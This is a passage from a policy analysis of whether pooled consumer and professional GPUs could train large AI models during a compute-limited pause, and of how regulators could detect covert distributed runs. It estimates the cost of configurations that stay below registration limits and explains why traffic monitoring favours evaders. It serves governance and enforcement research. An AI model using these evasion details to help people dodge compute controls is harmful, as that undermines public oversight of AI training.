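| | Effective speed (FLOP/s) | Colossus 2 is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 8.8 × 10^20 | 1 |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 6 × 10^20 | 1.4 |
| Largest site, December 2025 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 |
| Home GPUs, high case | 7 × 10^18 | 120 |
| Professional GPUs, high case | 5 × 10^18 | 160 |
| Professional GPUs, middle case | 1.5 × 10^17 | 5,700 |
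| Home GPUs, middle case | 7 × 10^16 | 13,000 |
| Covenant-72B, average | 7 × 10^16 | 13,000 |
| Pluralis-8B, average | 9 × 10^15 | 100,000 |
| Professional GPUs, low case | 6 × 10^15 | 150,000 |
| Home GPUs, low case | 4 × 10^15 | 220,000 |

The rows for the two public runs give their raw arithmetic, before any penalty for training many copies of the model. The estimates for pools assume 16-bit training, which is slower. If Colossus 2 also trained in 16-bit at 40% utilization, it would reach 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the gap between it and each pool would shrink by a third.

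At 20% utilization, all the world's gaming cards together, equivalent to 5.7 million H100s, would do about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, only 1.3 times as much as the single Colossus 2 site. The owners of some 114 million PCs would have to leave them running day and night, and the organizers would have to solve the memory and network problems that rule out most of those cards.

The middle-case pools also fall short of much smaller clusters. Marin, the open project that received eleven NVIDIA systems from the Huang foundation, began its run in August 2026, and Open Athena expected the main training to end on December 1. To complete about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, Marin's 792 chips had to average roughly 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is more than both middle-case pools combined.

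Estimates for the large sites are uncertain as well. Epoch AI expects its computing figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. The top of the ranking can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed New Carlisle first on November 6, with Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The later figure for Colossus 2 is 1,246 megawatts.

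The largest single training run may also use only part of a data center, because the owner may divide it among customers or run many jobs at once. Companies can link several campuses for one run, though Epoch AI says this is uncommon and that nobody has demonstrated it at the largest scale. These uncertainties could make the gaps a few times larger or smaller, which matters little when the middle cases are thousands of times too small.

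A pool far behind the frontier can still do a lot of training. If the two middle-case pools could work together without further losses, they would perform the equivalent of 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, about twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The two high-case pools would perform about 1.1 × 10^26, nearly three times the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B.

### Scaling up Pluralis-8B

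A real run provides a check on these estimates. Pluralis-8B averaged 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s over 40 days, so matching the largest site of December 2025 would take

3 × 10^20 ÷ 8.9 × 10^15 ≈ 34,000

runs of the same size at once. Pluralis-8B had 330 contributor nodes, and 34,000 times 330 is about 11 million. This leaves out any further losses from coordinating so many machines.

Only about 60 of the 330 contributors were online at a time, so the scaled-up run would need about 2 million contributors online at once and 11 million in total over 40 days. If people kept leaving at the same rate, a longer run would need more.

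A more serious problem is that Pluralis supplied 44 nodes of its own, with more than half of the theoretical speed. Scaling everything up by 34,000 would require 1.5 million such nodes, which would amount to a very large data center fleet. Without them, contributors would have to do all the work. The 60 contributors did about 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s between them, so the pool would need

3 × 10^20 ÷ 3.5 × 10^15 × 60 ≈ 5 million

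contributors at any one moment, and about 28 million over 40 days. Only about 4.4 million gaming PCs in the world have enough graphics memory to qualify. Matching Colossus 2 would take 15 million contributors at once.

Besides adding speed, Pluralis's nodes were the only ones Avraham and colleagues used to collect parameters from every copy of a stage, average them and send them back. These nodes nearly always finished this work, while contributors' nodes often missed part of an exchange. In a pool made up only of strangers' machines, less reliable nodes would have to do the averaging. When an averaging node fails, its share of the parameters stays unaveraged in every copy, so the copies drift further apart.

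Coordination became harder even at 60 contributors. Nodes found one another through a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store among themselves. After contributors joined, looking up or adding an entry took nine to ten times as long because many requests passed through slow home or office connections. Averaging took up to eight times as long, but this was manageable because it ran in the background, and the delays later shrank. File-sharing networks use similar directories with millions of participants, so size alone need not make them unworkable, but a delay of a few seconds is a much bigger problem for a training run than for file sharing.

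Recruitment would be harder still. Applications for Pluralis-8B came from 612 internet addresses, and the version without operator nodes would need about 8,000 contributors at once for each of those addresses. Many people were willing to return, however, since 106 of the 208 addresses admitted were admitted again later.

### Whether the gap is closing

The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

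Epoch AI did not expect the fast growth of decentralized training to continue, because it doubted that the networks could gather enough hardware. Using Folding@home and Bitcoin as guides, it estimated that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and their training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. It concluded that this growth could last another three to six years.

Those numbers are not quite consistent. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years would imply growth of about fourfold a year, which is slower than growth at the frontier. At either rate, pooled runs would use up the available hardware before they caught up, so the correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

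Recent record runs also suggest slower growth. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP in late 2024. Consilience had used 2.9 × 10^23 when Lidin and colleagues tested it, and Covenant-72B reached 4.8 × 10^23 in March 2026. That is an eightfold increase over INTELLECT-1 in a little over 15 months, or about fivefold a year. Growth of 20-fold a year would have put the record at 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2026 and 2.4 × 10^25 by the end of the year.

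If no larger run has finished since March, average growth since INTELLECT-1 has been only about 2.8-fold a year, but with so few runs, one large project could change that average substantially. Epoch AI's longer trend also starts from the tiny experiments of 2020, which were easy to scale up tenfold, whereas INTELLECT-1 already needed more than a hundred H100s.

Some developers of these networks have not been trying to set compute records. After Consilience, Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the network would train several new models in parallel, with more attention to quality. This may produce better models, but it divides the network's hardware among them.

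BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 that the part of the Bittensor network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter model. If the model used every parameter to process every token, training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 56 years at Covenant-72B's average speed. A model that used only some of its parameters for each token would need much less computation, but the network would probably still have to grow many times over.

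Model size can be a misleading measure of progress for the same reason. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and Cruz reports that it trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-center setup. This is good evidence that a large model can run across single GPUs in different places. But Cruz describes it as an early run, and one set of 16 A100s at 30% utilization would take about 25 years to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter.

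Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity at the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.1. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by sites with 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the fastest pool today still runs at Covenant-72B's speed, and that speed grows fivefold a year, the largest site would be nearly 6,000 times faster than the pool in January 2028, compared with 13,000 times now.

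If pools grew fivefold a year and the largest site grew 3.3-fold, the pools would need about 23 years to catch up. If the pools grew 20-fold a year, they would need a little over five years, but by then the largest site would be about 400 times as fast as all of today's gaming cards combined at 20% utilization. Pools could reach that speed only with huge numbers of new data-center chips, and home hardware would contribute very little.

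Pooled models can improve even if they fall behind in compute. Epoch AI expects better algorithms and chips to help decentralized projects, which might then trail the frontier by less than their share of hardware suggests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. This one reader's impression suggests a lag of two or three years.

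### What the comparison leaves out

Even a pool that could do enough arithmetic might be unable to train the kind of model that a frontier developer would. The December 2025 site could do about 10^27 FLOP in 40 days, which suits a model with about 3 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That is 340 times as many parameters as Pluralis-8B has. If each card held as large a piece of the model as in the Pluralis-8B run, every batch would pass through about 2,400 stages instead of seven. If cards also waited 139 milliseconds for each piece of work, as they typically did in that run, each trip through the model would include more than five minutes of waiting.

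Cards could work on other text in the meantime, but keeping 2,400 stages busy would require thousands of pieces of text to be in progress at once. The organizers could instead train a smaller model on more text, which would simplify the network but usually give a worse model for the same compute.

Newer model designs make the memory problem worse. Marin's model uses only about a twenty-third of its parameters for any one token, but all of them take up memory, so a card full of parameters does correspondingly less arithmetic per token. The data that stages pass to each other shrinks much less than the arithmetic does, so a slow connection becomes a bottleneck sooner. Designers adopted these models to save arithmetic, but a pool of gaming cards is shorter of memory and network speed than of arithmetic.

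Frontier developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of total compute at the end of 2025, more than four times the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, the largest site it was using then. Such totals combine research, training and running finished models, so the amount used for experiments can't be determined from them. A pool that matched one site would have only a fraction of such a developer's total compute.

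Covenant-72B shows why experiments matter. Its progress began to level off after about 110,000 training steps, and the team found that reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. A large developer would try to find such problems in advance with many smaller runs. A pool can do that too, but each test takes machines away from the main run, and volunteers may be less keen to contribute to a run the organizers expect to discard.

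Pools can avoid some of this cost by using other people's research. Covenant-72B followed the design of Meta's Llama 3, used the system from Google's Gemma 3 for dividing text into tokens, and trained mostly on a public collection of web text. A pool can get much of the benefit of experiments it could never afford, as long as others keep publishing the results.

Using a finished model takes compute as well. Suppose a million people each have a 100-billion-parameter model write 10,000 tokens a day, at two operations per parameter for each token:

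1 million × 10,000 × 2 × 100 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The middle-case home pool can do about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s before efficiency losses, so this work would use about 15% of that. It would occupy a much larger share of the cards, because chips run at much lower utilization when generating text than when training.

If the organizers publish the parameters, people can run the model on their own hardware, which leaves the pool free to train. Pluralis instead gives each participant only one stage of the model, so that nobody ever holds all of it and its value stays with the contributors. A pool like that would have to run the model for its users as well as train it.

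## Detecting training spread over many sites

Together, the two middle-case pools could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in under two months. A regulator's chance of noticing in time depends mostly on who organizes the run. An open volunteer run needs strangers to contribute, so it has to advertise. In a private covert run, one organization controls all the machines, tells nobody and keeps each site below the registration limit.

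Rahman modeled the covert case, with sites linked at 100 Mbps and up to two years for training. The cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP was two sites with 16 H100s each, at about $1.6 million. Matching the compute of Llama 3.1-405B took 625 sites and $441 million. Rahman also rated six countermeasures:

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
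| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgment. No government is known to have searched for a covert run of this kind, so there is no experience to check them against.

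### Network traffic

Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, but an internet provider can still see how much data a customer sends, when, and to which addresses.

In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues report that participants exchange data for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, using at most 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. The average American connection uploads at 57 Mbps and downloads at 310 Mbps, according to speed-test figures that Rahman cites. A participant's traffic therefore looks rather like that of an office backing up its files about three times an hour.

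Volume is more revealing than speed. The organizers compressed each update 146-fold, so a participant had to upload about

72 billion × 32 bits ÷ 146 ≈ 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

per round. At 110 Mbps that takes more than two minutes, so the published figures do not quite fit together, and the real speeds may have been higher. Each participant also downloaded the updates of about 16 others, another 32 gigabytes. With 68 rounds a day, this comes to some 2.3 terabytes daily, while a typical American household uses less than one terabyte a month. A provider would notice that much traffic at a house. It would be unremarkable in a data center or a large server room, which is where machines with eight B200s usually are.

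Home cards in a run like Pluralis-8B would send less, but their steady traffic of about 40 Mbps still adds up to 430 gigabytes a day, which is a lot for a home. Cloud backups, security cameras and file sharing can produce similar totals. If a country has 30 million broadband lines and one in a thousand carries that much for other reasons, a search for 300 participants would also flag 30,000 uninvolved customers, or a hundred for every participant.

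The timing of traffic doesn't help much in identifying training, because runs exchange data on different schedules. The nodes in Pluralis-8B sent data almost continuously, while those in INTELLECT-1 went 38 minutes between exchanges. Rahman calculates that a covert run could exceed 10^25 FLOP with under 40 Mbps of traffic per site, and concludes that evaders seem to have the advantage, though more research is needed. Monitoring would also require providers to analyze records of everyone's connections, which can reveal people's habits even without the content.

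Slowing the internet would hinder training much more than monitoring traffic would. In Rahman's model, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs $31 million at 100 Mbps, $119 million at 30 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. But a 10 Mbps cap would cut the average American upload speed by more than 80%, and a government would have to impose it on everyone.

### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies know much more about their customers than internet providers do. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that cloud companies could catch developers who split a large run into small rented jobs. Their method uses records of what hardware a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves in and out, most of which the companies already keep.

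A program first compares each job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with set thresholds. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as possible training. The program then adds up the compute of a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, somebody inspects the jobs. The method accepts false alarms because few customers can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection costs little.

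Seferis and Fist suggest setting the data threshold at the model's size times the number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude. For Covenant-72B, 145 gigabytes times 165,000 training steps is 24,000 terabytes, so a threshold a thousand times lower would be 24 terabytes. A participant who stayed for the whole run would have moved nearly 190 terabytes. Modern compression therefore leaves traffic far above the "almost zero" level at which they say the method fails.

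Cloud monitoring has more trouble with many small participants. Seferis and Fist assume that each part of a split-up frontier run would itself be a large job, and propose flagging single jobs at about 10^24 FLOP. Each participant in Covenant-72B did only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Any who rented hardware were unrelated customers, so cloud companies would have to compare records with each other to connect them. Kryś and colleagues make the same point about matching data volumes and internet addresses, and they judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. Cloud monitoring doesn't cover home PCs.

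### Payments and purchases

Training runs that pay participants in tokens leave a public record. Covenant-72B ran on the Bittensor blockchain, and Lidin and colleagues used the blockchain's records to count at least 70 participants. The true number may be higher because they counted identity numbers, which can pass from one owner to another. An investigator could make the same count from anywhere without a warrant.

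The blockchain doesn't contain names. But participants who want to spend their earnings generally sell the tokens through an exchange, and most large exchanges must check their customers' identities. A court order to the exchange can then identify the person behind an account number. This intrudes on that person's privacy by exposing their other transactions on the same account, but it affects far fewer people than monitoring internet traffic would.

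The organizers of a covert run have no reason to pay in public tokens, but they do have to buy or rent hardware. Seferis and Fist compare splitting up a training run with splitting up bank deposits, as does *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money is legal, and banks look for customers who make many deposits just below the limit. A pause could likewise make it illegal to divide hardware to avoid registration, and have sellers report suspicious patterns of orders.

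The comparison works best for large runs. Rahman argues that authorities in market economies could easily detect private purchases worth millions to billions of dollars. That is believable for $441 million of chips but much less so for $1.6 million, since NVIDIA alone sells more than $100 billion of data-center hardware a year. A bank also sees every transaction a customer makes through it, while a GPU dealer sees only its own sales, and nobody keeps central records of secondhand cards. Volunteers leave no such trace, because they bought their cards years ago to play games.

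### Recruitment, admission and storage

Open runs are easy to find because their organizers want people to find them. Pluralis published a dashboard of its run's progress. It also operated the Authorizer, a service that admitted every node and that Avraham and colleagues describe as a "singleton component". The Authorizer checked that each new node was running unaltered software, assigned it to a pipeline stage that needed more nodes, and limited how many could join at once. Another Pluralis service recorded each node's GPU use and network traffic. A court with power over the company could therefore ask for a list of contributors' internet addresses and a log of what their machines did.

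Covenant-72B had no admission list, but other parts of its training process were visible. Participants uploaded their updates to storage accounts at the internet company Cloudflare, and everyone on the network could see where those accounts were. A separate program, the validator, scored the updates and announced which ones to use. Anyone with suitable hardware could have joined, including an investigator.

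Little else looks like this, so false alarms are rare. The loss of privacy is also small, at least until authorities ask for contributors' addresses. But Kryś and colleagues note that developers of these systems want to remove every central coordinator. Avraham and colleagues write that Agora can train a model without the Authorizer, which is meant to make coordination easier and keep out malicious nodes. Future projects may therefore have fewer services that a court can reach, though they would still have to tell strangers how to join.

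### How investigators have found hidden mining

China's crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in 2021 is the largest test so far of a government's ability to find scattered computing. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in certain mining pools, which combine miners' work and divide the rewards. By their estimates, China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much in a month. The researchers concluded that many had probably kept mining in secret.

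In January 2022 the estimate was still 21%. The whole network then made about 190 × 10^18 guesses per second, and good machines used about 30 joules per trillion guesses, so the hidden miners drew at least

190 × 10^18 × 0.21 × 30 ÷ 10^12 ≈ 1.2 billion watts

or 1.2 gigawatts, enough to run more than 800,000 data-center GPUs. The estimate is rough, because internet addresses can point to the wrong country and the pools in the sample may not be typical.

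Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reports of mining, and officials elsewhere in China looked for unusual electricity use and traced internet addresses that contacted mining pools. Some of those addresses led to universities and state-owned companies. The central government threatened to raise electricity prices for institutions that mined. These efforts eliminated large public mines but evidently left many smaller ones.

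This suggests that AI chips would be hard to find by their electricity use. Sixteen H100s need 22 kilowatts, which is no more than many small businesses use. But China's miners had an advantage over a covert AI developer. They already owned their machines and could earn money from the worldwide Bitcoin network without organizing anything, while a developer has to acquire scarce chips and make them all work on one model.

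Investigators have had more success with mining malware, which secretly uses other people's computers to mine. Owners may notice a slow machine or a noisy fan, and antivirus programs recognize many of the mining programs. The infected computers also have to connect to outside servers. In January 2018 the security company Proofpoint and its partners took over some of the internet addresses used by Smominru, a network of infected machines, and counted more than 526,000 computers. A mining pool then blocked the criminals' account. Proofpoint thought the criminals might have lost a third of their machines, but they continued with the rest.

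Payment records were just as useful for tracing illegal mining. In 2019 Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil analyzed about 4.5 million malware samples and extracted the accounts where the programs sent their earnings. Many mining pools publish what they pay to each account. By matching the accounts to these payments, the researchers grouped samples into campaigns, estimated what each campaign had earned, and linked over 4% of all coins of the cryptocurrency Monero to illegal mining.

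A training run has weak points similar to those of a malware network, because its nodes must also contact each other or a shared service, and may receive payments. But people install antivirus software to get rid of malware, whereas a volunteer has chosen to run the training program and has no reason to report it. A government that wanted to find the program would therefore have to search computers against their owners' wishes.

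### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. Rahman considers this especially effective against scattered training, which needs more chips for the same result because it is less efficient than training in one place. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of the same research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects governments to find and track a very large share of existing AI chips when the treaty begins.

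The share of chips that governments must account for depends on the run. If they missed 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, 160,000 would be unaccounted for, or 5,000 times as many as Rahman's two-site run needs. A 99% complete registry could make a covert frontier-scale run very difficult but still leave enough chips for many runs at the treaty's limit.

Location checks are meant to keep such a registry accurate. In the most discussed version, a trusted server sends a chip an encrypted challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in fiber, a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, and every millisecond of delay along the route adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. The check can show that a chip has left the country, but it can't distinguish a data center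 from a basement in the same city. An inspector looking for scattered sites would want to make that distinction, and would get a more useful clue from a chip that stopped responding.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research center, concluded that such checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It found the checks useful for producing leads for inspectors, but warned of serious shortcomings that had received too little attention.

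To stop chip smuggling to China, the US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, however, said that staff of NVIDIA, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not confirm this.

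*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act. The version that a House committee passed in March covers chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not apply to chips in an American university's server room. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft it examined also excluded consumer hardware. Rahman expects that many older chips can't be given such checks after manufacture, which would leave another gap.

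Gaming cards would therefore stay unregistered, and registering them would be a much bigger intrusion. Governments would have to record the owners of perhaps 150 million PCs, nearly all of whom only play games on them. The draft treaty's treatment of these cards is also slightly unclear. Its definition of a cluster counts "accelerator memory", but MIRI explains the limit as one on high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't have. If all accelerator memory counts, an owner could keep up to 40 RTX 5090s in one building without registering, but if only high-bandwidth memory counts, the limit would depend on the cards' speed alone and would be about 75.

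### Insiders and inspections

The people who work on a covert run may be its greatest weakness. Somebody has to buy the machines, install them and visit when they break, and any of them could talk. Suppose each person who knows about a run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it that year is 95% if five people know and 5% if 300 do.

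Whistleblowing works best against large runs. MIRI describes an operation with tens of thousands of sites and argues that its organizers could never be sure everyone would stay silent. But the cheapest configurations in Rahman's paper for training up to 10^26 FLOP all have fewer than 5,000 sites, and the one for 10^24 FLOP has two, which a handful of people could look after. The treaty's memory limit helps by forcing larger runs to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. It does not affect the two-site run, because 16 H100s have exactly the memory the limit allows.

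Rewards could make each person more likely to report. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations of US export controls between 10% and 30% of the fines collected, according to the text on congress.wiki (2026). They could report anonymously but might have to give their names to receive the money. A fired whistleblower could get the job back with double the lost pay. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible.

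The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), but the bill was still waiting in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

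Even if the bill became law, it would reward reports of smuggled chips, not of forbidden training. Rahman proposes a parallel program for training runs. A reward that depends on fines would suit cases where a company trains covertly, because a company with millions of dollars of chips can pay a large fine. It would do little against volunteers, who couldn't pay much. Insiders would also have little to report, since the organizers of an open run publish most of what an insider could reveal.

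Inspections can turn a suspicion into proof. Both the treaty and Rahman favor challenge inspections, held at short notice so that the owner can't clear the site first. The precedent is nuclear arms control, under which the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. The Chip Security Act lists only "periodic" audits, as one of several options, and Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that a predictable visit gives people time to move things.

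Finding one site may prove little, because owning 16 H100s would be legal and MIRI expects the owner to deny doing anything forbidden with them. Records on the machine might still lead to other sites. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because newer training software can keep running when some sites drop out. That is practical for 34 sites belonging to one company, but for volunteers it would mean searching thousands of private homes, each for a single graphics card, and every search would need legal grounds.

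### Stopping a run after finding it

The mildest measures against an open run target its organizers. If a court had shut down the Authorizer during Pluralis-8B, no new contributors could have joined. Contributors stayed for about three days on average, so if they had kept leaving at the same rate, about a third would have remained after three days and a tenth after a week. Pluralis also operated the first and last stages of the model, and the run would have stopped immediately without those stages.

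A run like Covenant-72B would be harder to end. Cloudflare could close the storage accounts and exchanges could refuse the token, but every participant would have a full copy of the model and could continue training it with others. If the organizers were abroad or anonymous, the government would be left with blocking the run's traffic or pursuing participants one by one. The middle case for home cards has about 11,000 participants, each of whom would contribute very little and might break no rule individually. Many would probably stop if the government told them that taking part was illegal, but people who had joined to defy a pause would not.

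A covert run may go unnoticed for months or years, especially if it is small. But once investigators identify the owner through an insider or purchase records, they have one organization to charge, a limited number of sites to search, and expensive chips to seize.

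## Would leakage through consumer and idle hardware undermine a pause?

Authorities would miss some unregistered training whatever methods they used, so the success of a pause depends partly on what that training could achieve. The argument that it would defeat a pause has four premises:

1. The rules exempt home graphics cards and small groups of professional chips.
2. Somebody could pool enough of this hardware to train large models.
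3. Those models would advance the frontier within one or two years.
4. Authorities would not stop the training in time.

People who disagree about leakage often compare it with different things. Epoch AI, comparing it with the frontier, judged in December 2025 that frontier-scale training over the internet was technically feasible, but thought decentralized developers were unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade. It added that their projects still limit which sizes of model governments can regulate through large data centers. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about multi-site training were overstated because so few companies own enough chips.

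However, a legal limit on training can be far below the frontier. Rahman finds that developers could exceed proposed training limits by spreading hardware over sites too small to require registration, and recommends tighter rules to prevent this.

Kryś and colleagues worry more about oversight, because they expect governments to find it harder to detect training and shut it down. But they think export controls will stay useful, since the new methods let people use chips in different places without reducing the number they need. They also think governments may not need to intervene if models trained on pooled hardware stay well behind the frontier and society builds good defenses in the meantime.

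Buterin accepts some leakage in order to leave consumer devices alone. He argues in *d/acc* that reducing the world's compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could determine whether people defeat a runaway AI.

### What the rules exempt

Buterin's proposal exempts home hardware, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP for everyone, including people who don't have to register anything. Ten thousand gamers who together trained a model above that limit would violate the treaty.

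On paper, the consumer exemption is too large for Buterin's target. The world's gaming cards have a combined theoretical speed of about 5.7 million H100s, and about 16 million H100-equivalents of AI chips were running at the end of 2025. Idling every one of those AI chips would have removed only

16 ÷ (16 + 5.7) ≈ 74%

of the total, well short of 90%.

The share is higher now because companies have since installed so many AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips sold tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies sold about 13 million that year. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies would sell about 33 million in 2026, and about 42 million would be running in December, allowing three months for installation. Idling all of them would remove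 88%.

But most gaming cards have too little memory for a run like Pluralis-8B. If we count only those with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, the cut would have been 96% at the end of 2025 and would be nearly 99% now. So Buterin's exemption is compatible with his target if "compute" means hardware that can help train a large model.

Professional chips can be exempt if the rules apply to sites rather than to individual chips. A registry with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, for example, would not cover a university's eight-H100 server. Under Buterin's proposal, every industrial chip would need weekly signatures wherever it was, so withholding them would stop that server within days. But the signatures work only on chips made with the necessary component. If the stock kept tripling every year, older chips would still make up 11% of it after two years, and their share would take more than four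 years to fall to 1%. A pause before then would need some other way to deal with them.

### How a pause changes the comparison

The middle estimates for home and professional hardware add up to an effective capacity of about 560 H100s, and the high estimates to about 31,000. During a pause the frontier clusters would be off, so this hardware would make up a larger share of the remaining capacity. The table uses the late-2025 figure of 16 million H100-equivalents and assumes that the remaining chips could train at normal utilization.

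| Cut in AI chips | H100-equivalents left | Middle-case pools compared with these | High-case pools compared with these |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 million | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1.6 million | 0.04% | 2% |
| 99% | 160,000 | 0.4% | 19% |

With today's larger stock, these percentages would be a little over a third as high, although there are probably more professional chips in small groups now too.

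Even after a 99% cut, the middle-case pools would be small compared with the remaining chips, but those chips would not be allowed to train large models. The draft treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, which the middle-case pools could exceed. A volunteer project of a size that few people notice today could therefore become the largest training run in the world.

A pause would also change what hardware is worth. According to Epoch AI, hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. Buterin's method would stop industrial chips, so they could no longer run existing models for customers. Many of those customers would look for exempt hardware, and rental prices for gaming cards would probably rise steeply. High prices could bring millions of cards onto the market, as Ethereum mining once did. But anyone who wanted to train on those cards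 would have to outbid people who wanted to use a model right away.

The draft treaty would let data centers keep running existing models under supervision. That should keep GPU rental prices closer to normal, so fewer gamers would have a reason to rent out their cards. A pause that lets people keep using AI may leak less than one that shuts AI down entirely.

People's motives are harder to predict. Some people would join a pool to defy the pause, and skilled engineers from idled companies might help them. A strong financial incentive could raise participation well above the 1% of home hardware owners in the middle case, but governments could act against anyone who paid participants openly.

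Somebody could therefore plausibly pool enough hardware for a 10^24 FLOP training run, but pooling enough to train a frontier model is much less plausible.

### Whether a pool could advance the frontier

A pause would make it easier to catch up with frontier models, because their training compute would stop growing. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs, at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. This implies roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which was released in 2025. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest models of late 2026 used about ten times as much as Grok 4. In a year, the middle-case pools could do the equivalent of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninetieth of Grok 4's compute.

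Better algorithms would let the same hardware train more capable models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. Suppose the organizers of a pool used the first year of a pause to recruit people and adopt better methods, then trained for the whole second year. The table shows how much compute the same result would have needed at the start of the pause.

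| Gain from algorithms in the first year | Middle-case pools | High-case pools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP |

The middle-case pools would not reach Grok 4's compute within two years even with the fastest progress, and would fall far short of a late-2026 model. The high-case pools would pass Grok 4 with a threefold gain but would need a larger one to match the newest models. They would also need more than a million home participants, thousands of professional servers, and software that can split an enormous model across them. So the premise is probably false for models that a pool trains from scratch during a one- or two-year pause, though the high case leaves some doubt.

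The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms would improve during a pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on how hard new ideas have become to find and how much compute researchers have for experiments. In that model, taking away most of the compute would slow algorithmic progress too. But the model leaves out researchers' labor, so it would underestimate progress if researchers can find improvements with small experiments. It also excludes the possibility that AI systems do the research and speed up their own progress. That matters if a pause allows companies to keep running their existing models, which could work on better algorithms.

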